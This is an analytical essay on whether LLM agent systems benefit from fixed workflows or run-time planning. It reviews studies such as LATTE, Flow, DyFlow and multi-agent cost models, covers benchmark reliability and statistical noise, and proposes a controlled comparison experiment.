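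| Share covered (c) | Fixed workflow | Planner | Fixed workflow, with the planner for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 72% | 76% | 84% |
| 90% | 81% | 78% | 87% |
| 95% | 86% | 79% | 89% |

The last column assumes that the system always recognises an unfamiliar request, which is hard in practice.

The fixed workflow costs less to run, so it can earn more per request even when it solves fewer requests. Suppose a solved request is worth $2, and a run costs $0.05 with the fixed workflow and $0.20 with the planner. At 80% coverage, the fixed workflow earns 0.72 × $2 − $0.05 = $1.39 per request and the planner earns 0.76 × $2 − $0.20 = $1.32. If a solved request is worth $20, the planner earns more, $15.00 against $14.35. This calculation assumes a failure is worth $0, but a wrong answer that someone acts on can cost far more than the run.

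Wang and colleagues, who designed DyFlow, prove that the best possible dynamic planner does at least as well as the best possible fixed workflow, because the planner could always choose the same steps. A real planner may be far from the best possible one, but a second result in the same paper limits the loss. If the planner's choice at step t lowers expected reward by at most ε_t, the total loss over T steps is at most ε_1 + … + ε_T. With ten steps and a possible loss of two percentage points at each, the planner could end up 20 points below the best achievable result. Only tests can show how large the loss is for a particular model.

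### Revising a task graph or freezing it

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compares a team that revises its plan with one that can't. In its system, LATTE, a lead agent and four workers share a graph of subtasks. The lead drafts the first version, which has about four subtasks on average. Any agent can then add a subtask it discovers, and idle workers can claim subtasks that are ready to start. The lead can take a stalled subtask away from a worker or order a check on a finished one. The lead reads the graph and the team's messages but not the workers' full histories.

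They set the team three tasks:

- **Data analysis:** find patterns in 400 simulated employee records whose column names gave nothing away.
- **Debugging:** repair eight planted bugs in a signal-processing library, with the test suite available.
- **Library extension:** extend two classes of a text-processing library and write six new modules.

The frozen version used the same software, but its lead agent had to write the complete graph before work began. The other systems compared were a lead agent directing workers through messages, five equal agents with no lead, and MetaGPT. Mieczkowski and colleagues ran every combination ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten times with GPT-5.2, for 300 runs. The token and time figures below are averages over successful runs.

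| Team | Data analysis | Debugging | Library extension | Average | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 96% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Frozen graph | 88% | 44% | 40% | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| Lead and workers | 94% | 90% | 23% | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Equal agents | 93% | 100% | 27% | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| MetaGPT | 75% | 32% | 6% | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

Revising the graph in LATTE raised average accuracy by 22 points and halved token use. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from debugging, where some repairs can only be verified after others are in place. Accuracy did not improve on library extension, where all the required functions were known from the start, although LATTE still used fewer tokens.

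The frozen version lost more than the ability to plan, however. It couldn't reassign a stalled subtask, add a check or create a repair task after a failed test. Workers couldn't pick up subtasks themselves, and the program called all four in every round even when they had nothing to do. An ordinary fixed workflow can include retries and timeouts. LATTE's lead took back stalled subtasks in 36% of runs, so such recovery probably accounts for part of the gap.

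The frozen graph also differs from the usual fixed workflow because a model wrote it after reading the request. The comparison is therefore between planning once and planning continuously. Nobody tested a workflow written by a developer who knew the job was debugging, such as a loop that runs the tests, sends each failure to a worker and repeats.

MetaGPT has steps that a developer fixed in advance, but its score is weak evidence against fixed workflows in general. Mieczkowski and colleagues used the 2023 code because it follows the procedure in the original paper. MetaGPT's designers built that procedure to write new software, but here it had to repair existing code and analyse data. Its Architect also decides where the files go, which may not be where the tests look for them.

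The other two teams are a harder comparison because their agents also decide what to do as they go. LATTE's lead over the equal agents, 80% to 74%, could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and the two were about equally fast. But agents in LATTE overwrote one another's work 4.3 times per run, compared with 35.4 times among the equal agents and 22.8 times in the team with a lead but no graph. Compared with teams that already adapt, the shared graph mainly saves tokens.

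### Repairing a plan after a fault

*Flow* (Niu, Song and colleagues, 2025) also updates its graph while it works. A model writes several candidate graphs for each request, and a program picks the one that allows the most parallel work, breaking ties in favor of the graph with the more even spread of connections. After a batch of subtasks finishes, the model reviews the results and can add, remove, edit or rerun subtasks. In one run, the agents responsible for a game's interface and its computer opponent returned nothing, so the model added two subtasks to redo their work.

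Niu and colleagues tested Flow, AutoGen, MetaGPT and CAMEL on three jobs: making a five-in-a-row game with a simple computer opponent, a set of lecture slides and a conference website. Each framework tried each job five times, and each attempt was scored on three yes-or-no checks. With GPT-4o mini, Flow averaged 93%, MetaGPT 71%, AutoGen 67% and CAMEL 49%.

These scores reflect the frameworks' prompts and roles as well as their orchestration. In four of its five attempts at the game, MetaGPT misread the request and wrote tic-tac-toe, an error that a different order of steps would not necessarily have prevented. On the website task, MetaGPT and Flow both scored 80%.

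A second experiment changed only the orchestration. Niu and colleagues replaced the output of some randomly chosen subtasks with the word "none" and ran Flow with and without updates:

| Job | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 46% | 87% |
| Five-in-a-row | 0% | 93% |
| Slides | 67% | 93% |

The gains are large even for five attempts per cell. Without updates, the next agent carried on as if it had the missing piece, and the parts of the program no longer fitted together. But the fault was easy to detect. A fixed workflow with a single rule, "if a subtask returns nothing, run it again", would have caught every planted error. The experiment shows that a workflow needs some way to recover, but not that a model has to provide it. A better test would use faults that only a planner could handle, such as a plausible but wrong result, or a finding that makes a later subtask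 unnecessary.

Niu and colleagues give no success rates for Flow without updates when nothing goes wrong, but they did measure its running time. Updates with GPT-4o mini lengthened the average run by 20% for the game and 57% for the slides, and hardly at all for the website. Even with updates, Flow was faster than the other frameworks in most comparisons, partly because it runs independent subtasks at the same time, though MetaGPT was faster on the slides.

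The models also revised their plans heavily. Depending on the job, GPT-4o mini changed 35% to 53% of the original subtasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5 changed 44% to 71%. Nobody checked which changes helped, so some may have been unnecessary.

### Planning once, planning repeatedly and searching in advance

Wang and colleagues compared DyFlow, whose designer replans after each stage, with AFlow, which reuses one workflow that it found before deployment. This is the closest to a direct comparison of a planner with a well-made fixed workflow, because both systems used the same building blocks and ran their steps on the same small open model, Phi-4.

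The five benchmarks test deduction in a social game (SocialMaze), medical questions (PubMedQA), hard maths problems (MATH), logic puzzles (LiveBench) and short Python functions (HumanEval). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Planned once" means that DyFlow's designer had to solve the whole problem in a single stage, without seeing any results.

| Method | SocialMaze | PubMedQA | MATH | LiveBench | HumanEval | Average |
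|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 6.5 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 40.0 | 86.6 | 53.4 |
| AFlow | 11.5 | 69.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 89.0 | 57.5 |
| DyFlow, planned once | 11.5 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 40.0 | 89.6 | 56.5 |
| DyFlow | 17.2 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 48.7 | 92.1 | 61.5 |

A plan written separately for each question did no better than AFlow's single workflow. Scores improved only when the designer could see results and plan again, which added five points on average. This supports the view that planning helps because of what a system learns during the run. The test may exaggerate the effect, though, because it made the designer plan everything at once after Wang and colleagues had trained it to plan in stages.

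DyFlow solved modestly more questions than AFlow. Over all five benchmarks, it solved 643 of 1,077 questions, compared with AFlow's 601. It solved six more of the 250 MATH problems and five more of the 164 HumanEval problems. Its largest relative gain was on SocialMaze, but both systems failed on most of those questions, with DyFlow solving 45 of 262 and AFlow 30.

DyFlow also cost more than AFlow, using about $0.30 worth of tokens on the MATH test compared with AFlow's $0.21. AFlow's search beforehand cost $2.82, about as much as answering 3,400 more MATH problems with the finished workflow, so a search like that is worthwhile only for a task that comes up thousands of times. Training DyFlow's designer cost $4.07 for the MATH portion alone. DyFlow was therefore more expensive both before and after deployment, and the argument for using it depends on its accuracy.

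Wang and colleagues ran AFlow themselves, and its developers might have got better results from it. None of the benchmarks gives the system a search engine, a database or any other outside source. DyFlow's designer could therefore base its replanning only on the model's own earlier attempts, which are a much weaker reason to replan than a failed test or an unexpected file. The result may understate how much replanning can help an agent that works with real tools.

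### When splitting the work pays for itself

MetaGPT and LATTE both divide a task among several model calls. Each call repeats some of the context and adds its own output, whoever decided on the division. In *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, Zettl and Gosmar (2026) worked out when a multi-agent pipeline costs less than one call to a strong model.

Let α be the pipeline's total output tokens divided by those of the single call. Let f be the share of the pipeline's output that comes from a cheaper model, and r the cheaper model's price as a fraction of the strong one's. If output tokens make up most of the cost, the pipeline is cheaper when

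α[(1 − f) + f·r] < 1, which means f > (α − 1) / (α(1 − r))

Since f can't exceed 1, no division of labour saves money once α reaches 1/r. For example, if the cheap model costs half as much per token, a pipeline that doubles the number of tokens can't save money even if the cheap model does everything.

Zettl and Gosmar then ran the experiment on 50 short functions from HumanEval and 85 whole classes from ClassEval, a set of harder coding tasks. Their pipeline had a planner, a coder and a reviewer, each of them one model call. The strong model was Claude Opus 5.5, and the cheap one was Claude Haiku 5.5, at one fortieth of the price. They ran every task three times in six arrangements, for a total of 2,430 runs. The table gives the results for five of them on the 85 classes:

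| Arrangement | Solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| One call to Opus | 90.2% | $0.029 |
| One call to Haiku | 52.5% | $0.002 |
| Haiku decides which model answers | 55.3% | $0.009 |
| Three roles, all Opus | 89.4% | $0.088 |
| Three roles, with Haiku as planner and reviewer | 77.3% | $0.043 |

Over all 135 tasks, the all-Opus pipeline cost 3.2 times as much as the single call and took 3.2 times as long. Its success rate was half a percentage point lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

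The formula can mislead, as the mixed pipeline shows. The all-Opus pipeline produced 2.95 times the output of a single call, so by the formula the cheap model had to write more than 68% of the tokens for the pipeline to save money. Haiku wrote 74% in the mixed pipeline, which still cost 27% more than the single call. Haiku reasoned at greater length than Opus in the same roles, which raised α from 2.95 to 4.10 and the threshold to 78%. The formula also leaves out input tokens, which had grown about fivefold. Anyone who uses it has to measure α with the models they intend to deploy.

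The study doesn't directly test planning at run time, because the three roles always act in the same order. It does show how much overhead a planner has to make up for. A model that splits a task into roles needs extra context and output, as well as calls to decide on the split.

Zettl and Gosmar's tasks also leave a pipeline little room to improve. Opus solved all 50 functions with a single call each. None of the roles could run the code, so the reviewer had to find errors by reading it. Nearly all the failed programs ran but gave a wrong result in at least one test, a kind of mistake that running the code could have exposed. Zettl and Gosmar say that longer or vaguer tasks might give a reviewer more to do. They had predicted that the pipeline would solve more of the classes, and they belong to the group that develops the messaging protocol used in the experiment, so the result went against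 their interests.

The third row of the table is relevant to the idea of sending familiar requests to a fixed workflow and the rest to a planner. Haiku decided whether each task was small enough to handle itself. It kept 87% of the class tasks, and 28.8% of all the runs it kept, including those for functions, failed. Nearly half of the runs it passed to Opus were for tasks that Haiku had solved every time on its own. Zettl and Gosmar calculate that a perfect choice between a single Haiku call and a single Opus call would have solved 94.3% of the runs at half of Opus's cost per solved task. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the better model for each task was chosen using the same results. Even a more modest saving depends on judging difficulty in advance, and a short prompt to a cheap model did this poorly.

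### A single agent as the baseline

Neither LATTE nor Flow was tested against a single agent with the same tools, so part of their advantage over other teams might disappear in that comparison. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead of LATTE's planning could outweigh its benefits on short tasks that one agent can handle. They also cite research in which self-organising teams often fail to beat their best individual member. Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) is one of their sources for the finding that extra agents can lower performance when work must be done in sequence. Splitting such work among agents saves no time to offset the overhead of passing it between them.

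Yue and colleagues cite OneFlow, a 2026 system that supports the same objection. Its designers argue that one agent playing all the roles in turn can reproduce some of the gains of a multi-agent workflow, if the roles use the same backbone model and the agent can reuse its context. This is plausible because two roles on the same backbone differ only in their input, and a single agent that already has the files in its context doesn't need another agent's summary of them.

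But evidence against teams doesn't count against planning at run time, because a single agent in a loop also plans this way. It chooses each action after reading the last result and doesn't have to coordinate with other agents. A team can still give each member a shorter history. LATTE's workers, for instance, see only their own subtask and the ones directly before it. None of the four studies compared a fixed workflow, one looping agent and a planning team on the same long tasks, which would have separated the benefit of planning from the overhead of teamwork.

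### How the answer changes with the task

Yue and colleagues conclude from their survey that a static workflow is often enough when the possible steps are few enough to search through, a reliable test can separate good results from bad, and the same kind of request comes up often enough to justify the design work. One of their examples is generating code that has unit tests.

That seems to conflict with the LATTE result, where the frozen graph fell furthest behind LATTE on debugging, a task with a full set of tests. But tests make a fixed workflow safe only if it can respond to failures. A fixed loop of testing and repairing can do that, whereas LATTE's frozen graph couldn't create a new repair task after a failed test.

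When requests vary, Yue and colleagues recommend the least flexible method that will work. For the company note, the choice could look like this:

- **The requests differ mainly in difficulty.** A small firm with one product needs fewer searches than a conglomerate. The system can keep one workflow and skip the steps that an easy case doesn't need.
- **The requests need different steps.** A note on a bank and a note on a mining company may have little in common after the first search. A model can write a separate plan for each before the work starts.
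- **The work itself changes the plan.** The annual report may reveal that the company has just sold its main business. A model then has to revise the steps during the run.

Each of these gives the system more freedom and makes it harder to check. A workflow that only skips steps can't produce an arrangement the developer never approved. A planner that edits its own steps needs limits on tokens, tool calls and time, a rule for when to stop, and a way to detect loops. Yue and colleagues treat these limits as part of the workflow that should be tested with it.

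### What stronger models change

A better backbone model raises the success rates of both the planner and the fixed workflow, but it doesn't widen the workflow's coverage, which depends on what its author foresaw. In the earlier example, the fixed workflow needed to cover 86% of requests to beat the planner on success rate. If a stronger model raises s to 0.97, d_in to 0.95 and d_out to 0.85, it would need to cover about 98%. Below that, its remaining advantages would be cost, speed and predictability.

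Stronger models can also solve some tasks directly, without planning. Opus 5.5 needed no planner for short functions, and in Orogat and colleagues' tests, planning did not make the newest models more accurate on questions they could already answer. Many tasks that justified an elaborate workflow in 2023 now need only a single model call, or one agent with a few tools.

On harder tasks, by contrast, DyFlow helped a stronger model more. Wang and colleagues kept its designer the same and changed the model that carried out the steps. Compared with asking the same model to reason step by step, DyFlow raised GPT-4o mini's score on SocialMaze from 3.1% to 3.8%, and the stronger GPT-4.1 mini's from 21.0% to 42.8%. A good plan is of little use to a model that can't carry out the steps, so planning may help most when a task is just beyond what the model can do in one attempt.

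All of these models, including the two that ran LATTE, are older than the best ones available now. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, LATTE repaired every planted bug but scored 40% on the library extension, the same as the frozen graph. The team already knew which functions to write, so the failures there probably came from the code itself, which a better plan would not have fixed.

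## What can a comparison of frameworks show, and what can it not?

Tests of agent frameworks often disagree about which one is best, partly because the researchers compared different things. A claim that one framework beats another may be based on a table of features, scores on a shared set of tasks, an ablation, or a survey of developers. Each of these supports only some conclusions.

### Four kinds of comparison

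A feature table lists what each framework can do, such as run steps in parallel or connect to MCP tools, and is most useful for ruling a framework out. If a framework can run only one step at a time, no prompt will make it search for revenue, staff numbers and news at once. A "yes" is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how well the feature works or whether the model will use it. In Orogat and colleagues' trip-planning test, GPT-4o mini had a search tool but never called it until the prompt changed. Labels can mislead too, since one research group calls AutoGen dynamic and another calls it static.

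Scores on shared tasks compare whole packages, each consisting of a framework, its version, its default prompts and the model it calls. These scores help someone choose which software to install if their tasks resemble those in the test, but they can't show which part of a package caused a difference in results.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks and estimated the reliability of each ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. A highly reliable ranking would come out much the same if someone repeated the test under similar conditions. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, scored 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models alone scored 0.148 to 0.841, largely because a model's place depended on the software.

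An ablation can support a claim about cause because it changes one part and keeps the rest, but in practice other things often change too. For example, LATTE's frozen version lost the ability to reassign stalled work as well as the ability to replan. The effect may also hold for only one model. CrewAI's planning feature lowered GPT-4.1's score on maths problems by 26 points but did not lower Claude Opus 5's.

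A survey of developers can find problems that no benchmark tests for, such as an update that breaks working code. But a count of complaints doesn't show how often a framework fails, because it also depends on how many people use the framework. If one framework has 100,000 users and 1,000 complaints, and another has 2,000 users and 100 complaints, the first has ten times as many complaints but only a fifth as many per user.

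### What 34 tasks can tell apart

With GPT-4o, TaskWeaver solved 17 of the 34 tasks in the test by Lu and colleagues, and AutoGen solved 13. Suppose the 34 tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. For k successes in n tasks, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) for the success rate on the whole pool is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

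This gives about 34% to 66% for TaskWeaver and 24% to 55% for AutoGen, so the two intervals largely overlap.

Both frameworks tried the same tasks, so a paired test could still find a difference even though their intervals overlap. This test counts only the tasks that one framework solved and the other didn't. The published totals don't show which tasks those were, but the case most favourable to TaskWeaver is that it solved everything AutoGen solved plus four more. If the frameworks were equally good, the chance of all four tasks going to the same framework would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. If TaskWeaver had instead won five tasks and lost one, the figure would be 0.22. With no losses, it would have needed six wins to get below 0.05.

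A comparison needs about 280 tasks per framework, if the samples are independent, to have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real difference between success rates of 50% and 38%. Lu and colleagues had one-eighth as many.

Scores for single categories are even weaker evidence. With GPT-4o mini, TaskWeaver and AutoGen both scored 100% on file operations, but there were only four such tasks. A framework that solves 70% of file operations would get all four right about a quarter of the time. The scores are therefore weak support for Lu and colleagues' view that the two frameworks' architectures suit the smaller model on precise, procedural work.

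### Identical systems with different scores

An agent can also solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with three models in two frameworks. With a single run per task, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

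A score on 34 tasks is noisier than one on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. If outcomes vary as much per task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes 1.5 × √(500/34) ≈ 5.8 points on 34, or about two tasks. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of nearly three tasks, so TaskWeaver's lead of four tasks is less than one and a half standard deviations. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

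A significance test doesn't solve this if each system has run only once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared pairs of identical systems, using one score from each. Up to 26% of the comparisons falsely showed a significant difference at the 0.05 level.

In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested two ways for agents to share records of failed attempts. In the "pull" version, the agent's prompt starts with a summary of earlier failures. In the "intercept" version, the framework adds a warning whenever an agent repeats a tool call that has failed before. In the baseline, agents shared no records. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ²-bench and ran every task twice.

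During the first attempt at each task there were no failures on record, so neither kind of sharing had anything to do. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy confirmed from the code that the baseline and the intercept version would send equivalent requests, and they compared a sample of the requests byte by byte. Any gap between these two on the first attempt had to be noise. They then repeated the whole experiment:

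| First attempt, difference in success rate | First experiment | Repeat | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline minus intercept | +10 points | 0 | +5 |
| Pull minus baseline | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |
| Pull minus intercept | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |

The 18-point gap in the first experiment was statistically significant, even after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.012). The gap changed sign in the repeat, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy withdrew their explanation for it. With both experiments combined, the 95% interval for the difference between the baseline and the intercept version ran from −2 to +12 points. The highest upper limit for any pair was about 15 points.

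They compare these limits with ten published gains from multi-agent designs. Seven were below 12 points, including about 6 for AutoGen and less than 10 for MetaGPT, and one was between 12 and 15. The two above 15 were a 22-point gain on ALFWorld for Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes notes on its failures and tries again, and a 17.5-point gain on a travel-planning test. The ten gains come from eight papers, two of which appear twice.

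Kaliyev and Maryanskyy say that any of the seven gains may still be real in its own setting, and their own noise level changed with the setting. The gaps were close to zero on 30 airline tasks but reached 20 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 retail tasks. The comparison is best read as a warning about small tests, because noise shrinks as the number of tasks grows. AutoGen's 14-point lead over GPT-4 alone came from 5,000 maths problems, where the margin of error is about two points.

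Their table of sample sizes is more directly useful. Let Δ be the true difference between two systems, and d the share of tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. A paired test with 80% power then needs about

n = ( 1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²) )² / Δ²

tasks. With the 32% disagreement they measured, detecting a 10-point gap takes 249 tasks and a 5-point gap takes 1,003, while the retail part of τ²-bench has only 114. By the same formula, the gap between TaskWeaver and AutoGen would need about 180 paired tasks.

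### A ranking that changes with the model

More tasks would not help if the order of the frameworks depends on the backbone model. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, gives an example. S-Bus is a program that sits between agents and their shared notes. It rejects an agent's update if something the agent read has since changed. Khan compared it with three frameworks on software tasks based on SWE-bench. The table gives the share of successful runs:

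| System | GPT-4o mini, 4 agents | GPT-4o mini, 8 agents | Llama 3.1 8B, 4 agents | Llama 3.1 8B, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Bus | 73.9% | 71.4% | 84.6% | 72.2% |
| LangGraph | 70.1% | 75.9% | 33.3% | 69.4% |
| CrewAI | 39.8% | 41.2% | – | – |
| AutoGen | 88.0% | 88.6% | – | – |

With GPT-4o mini, S-Bus was far ahead of CrewAI and about level with LangGraph. With Claude Haiku 3, it was significantly behind CrewAI at every team size. With Llama 3.1 8B and four agents, it led LangGraph by 51 points.

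The reversal against CrewAI is the firmer result, because it held at every team size on 30 tasks. The Llama test had only 14 tasks with three runs each, and the lead fell to three points with eight agents. Khan also designed S-Bus, and describes GPT-4o mini as a model with which S-Bus "wins", although AutoGen beat it by at least 14 points with that model. Each agent in these tests wrote its own part of the shared notes, so S-Bus never had to reject an outdated update. The scores therefore compare ways of organising agents and do not test the feature for which Khan built S-Bus.

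The formula that Hardy and colleagues use for ranking models can be turned round to rank frameworks. Let σ_F² be the variance of the lasting differences between frameworks, and σ_FM² the variance that comes from particular frameworks suiting particular models. With n_M models and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the ranking can't exceed

σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_FM² / n_M)

If the two variances are equal, the reliability of a test with one model can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four models the limit is 0.8. Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097.

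### What else differs between two frameworks

Default prompts can decide a result, as AutoGen's instruction to print output may have done in the maths comparison with AutoGPT. A framework's prompt can also conflict with a benchmark's instructions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents are supposed to return a blank if they can't find the answer, but the framework's prompt instructed them to return an answer and set a field to "false". Models sometimes explained why they were not answering, and the benchmark counted the explanation as an answer.

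Runs may also have unequal budgets even when every framework has the same step limit. A single agent in a loop can handle a request that needs one piece of code in two model calls, one fewer than TaskWeaver, so a very low limit would make TaskWeaver look useless. Hardware is also part of the budget, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy cite an Anthropic study in which differences in processor and memory allowances changed scores on a coding benchmark by six points.

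Results also depend on the framework's version. Lu and colleagues tested AutoGen 0.2.36, but Microsoft later rewrote the framework, so their result is weak evidence about version 0.7.5, which Orogat and colleagues tested. The model can change as well. Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard team found that some providers replaced a model without notice while keeping its name, and that resellers could serve compressed copies. TaskWeaver's designers had already noticed that one model's performance drifted over time and differed between host machines.

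The mix of tasks can reverse a ranking. In the 34-task test with GPT-4o, which included 12 web-crawling tasks and 18 data-analysis tasks, TaskWeaver beat MetaGPT by 17 to 16. With those two counts swapped, the same success rates would have given TaskWeaver 14 and MetaGPT between 14 and 15. A developer who mostly needs web crawling should look at that category and not at the total. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75.

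Lu and colleagues' filter for solvable tasks makes sense for studying failures, but it raises every score. If they had started with 50 candidate tasks, for example, TaskWeaver's 17 successes would be 50% of the tasks they kept and 34% of those they considered. Such a filter can also favour one framework. If the filtering agent were built with TaskWeaver, it would keep tasks that TaskWeaver can handle and remove some that only MetaGPT could have solved. The paper doesn't name the agent that did the filtering.

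### Agents that ask questions

Most automatic tests treat an agent as a function that takes a task and returns an answer. Qiao and colleagues argued in the TaskWeaver paper that this is unfair to agents that hold a conversation. Suppose a user asks about today's weather. One agent replies that it is sunny in New York. Another asks whether the user means New York, and gives the same answer after the user says yes. A test that checks only the first reply would mark the second agent wrong.

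The proposed evaluation adds two roles, both of which a language model can play. The Examiner has the task description and talks to the agent, answering questions about the task without giving hints or solutions. When the agent presents its answer, the Examiner ends the conversation and passes the answer to the Judge, which compares it with the correct one.

The 34-task test had no Examiner, so a request for confirmation counted as a failure. An Examiner could have answered the planner that asked whether to use linear analysis, although the question would still have annoyed a real user. A fair test would let the agent ask questions and would report how many it asked.

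A simulated user such as the Examiner adds noise. In experiments by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, a model played the customer, and the conversations began to diverge after the customer's first message even when the set-ups were equivalent. This is another reason to run each task several times.

A Judge can also relax rules that are too strict, such as the exact match that the 34-task test required. On DSEval, one of the data-science tests they used, Qiao and colleagues separately counted answers that were nearly right but badly formatted and answers that changed the original data unnecessarily. Forgiving both faults raised TaskWeaver's pass rate with GPT-4 by 2.5 to 15 points, depending on the part of the test. Forgiving bad formatting is usually reasonable, but changing the user's data is a real fault that a lenient Judge might miss.

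### Accuracy at what cost

An agent can often score higher by trying more times. If one attempt solves a task with probability p, and the program can recognise a correct answer, then k independent attempts solve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5, five attempts give 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to fail the same tasks again, but the gain can still be large. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost 0% of problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million.

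Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argued from this that a test has to control for cost, even if nobody minds the expense, because otherwise it can't tell a better design from more attempts. They reran three coding agents on the 164 functions of HumanEval. Reflexion was one, and the others were LDB, which debugs its own code, and LATS, which explores alternative solutions. They compared these with three simple methods that had no agent design to speak of:

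- **Retry:** call the model again, up to five times, if the code fails the example tests.
- **Warming:** do the same, but raise the model's randomness a little each time.
- **Escalation:** start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming, a simple retry method, was about as accurate as the best of the three agents, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that time, and Kapoor and colleagues say that planning and reflection may help more on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench. But the agents' designers had credited their gains to debugging, search or reflection without testing whether simple retries would do as well.

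Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against cost. The systems worth considering are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other system beats them on both measures. In the 2025 leaderboard, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for an average benchmark.

On a web-browsing benchmark in the leaderboard, GPT-5 with the SeeAct framework cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to the framework, but the two systems also used different models with different prices. The pattern across models is better evidence that the framework matters, since Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct.

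Comparisons in dollars also go out of date quickly because prices change. OpenAI has cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since releasing it. Studies should report tokens as well, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. Lu and colleagues reported only success rates. The advice to a developer would be quite different if TaskWeaver used twice as many tokens as AutoGen to solve its four extra tasks than if it used half as many.

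### A test of static against dynamic orchestration

To find out whether planning at run time helps, an experiment has to change who chooses the next step and keep everything else the same. The best model among the studies so far is the experiment on coding pipelines by Zettl and Gosmar. Each of its main comparisons changed one thing: splitting the work into roles, adding a messaging protocol, or giving some roles to a cheaper model. A test of orchestration could have four versions:

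| Version | Who chooses the next step | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Developer's code | Before the run |
| One plan | Model | Once, after reading the request |
| Replanning | Model | After every result |
| Single agent | The model that does the work | After every result |

LangGraph or Microsoft Agent Framework could run the first three versions, because both support fixed and model-chosen routes. The three versions would use the same steps, prompts, tools, and rules for retrying failed steps and stopping slow ones. Sharing these rules avoids the problem with LATTE's frozen graph, which couldn't recover from failures. The single agent would have the same tools, to show how much of any difference comes from dividing the work among agents.

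Results also depend on who writes each version, as the very different scores of the two TaskWeaver agents on τ²-bench showed. So three developers should each write all four versions, with equal time for each and practice tasks that don't appear in the test.

A comparison should use three groups of tasks. In the first, a developer can list the steps beforehand. In the second, the steps differ between requests, but reading the request is enough to choose them. In the third, a result during the work changes what should happen next. The faults planted in the third group should include plausible wrong results as well as empty ones like those in the test of Flow. The researchers should write down their predictions before the first run. Zettl and Gosmar recorded theirs 25 minutes before they started, and two of the four were wrong.

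With 250 tasks in each group, the test could detect a gap of about ten points within a group if two versions disagree on about a third of the tasks. Using three backbone models would show whether the ranking depends on the model. Four versions, 750 tasks, three developers and three models make 27,000 runs. Running one developer's fixed workflow a second time with each model would add 2,250 runs and measure the noise between identical systems. Zettl and Gosmar's short coding tasks cost about 3 cents per run, and the runs on the 2025 leaderboard cost about $1.84 each. The whole test would cost about $800 to $54,000, depending on task length.

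Zettl and Gosmar also ran their conditions in rounds, each covering every combination of task and condition in a new random order. That way, a slowdown at the model's provider can't affect only one condition, and any unannounced change to a model would be spread over all four versions. They averaged the repeated runs of each task before comparing conditions, because three runs of one task don't count as three tasks.

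All four versions should have the same spending limit per task. Where the agent can check its own work, for example with unit tests, the fixed workflow should be able to spend any leftover money on retries. An Examiner would answer questions in each version, and a program would check the answers wherever possible.

The most informative tasks would be those where the results of earlier steps change the plan. If replanning beats both the single plan and the fixed workflow on these tasks, at equal cost and with all three models, the gain comes from choosing steps based on earlier results. If the fixed workflow catches up once it can spend the same money on retries, the apparent benefit of planning came from retrying.
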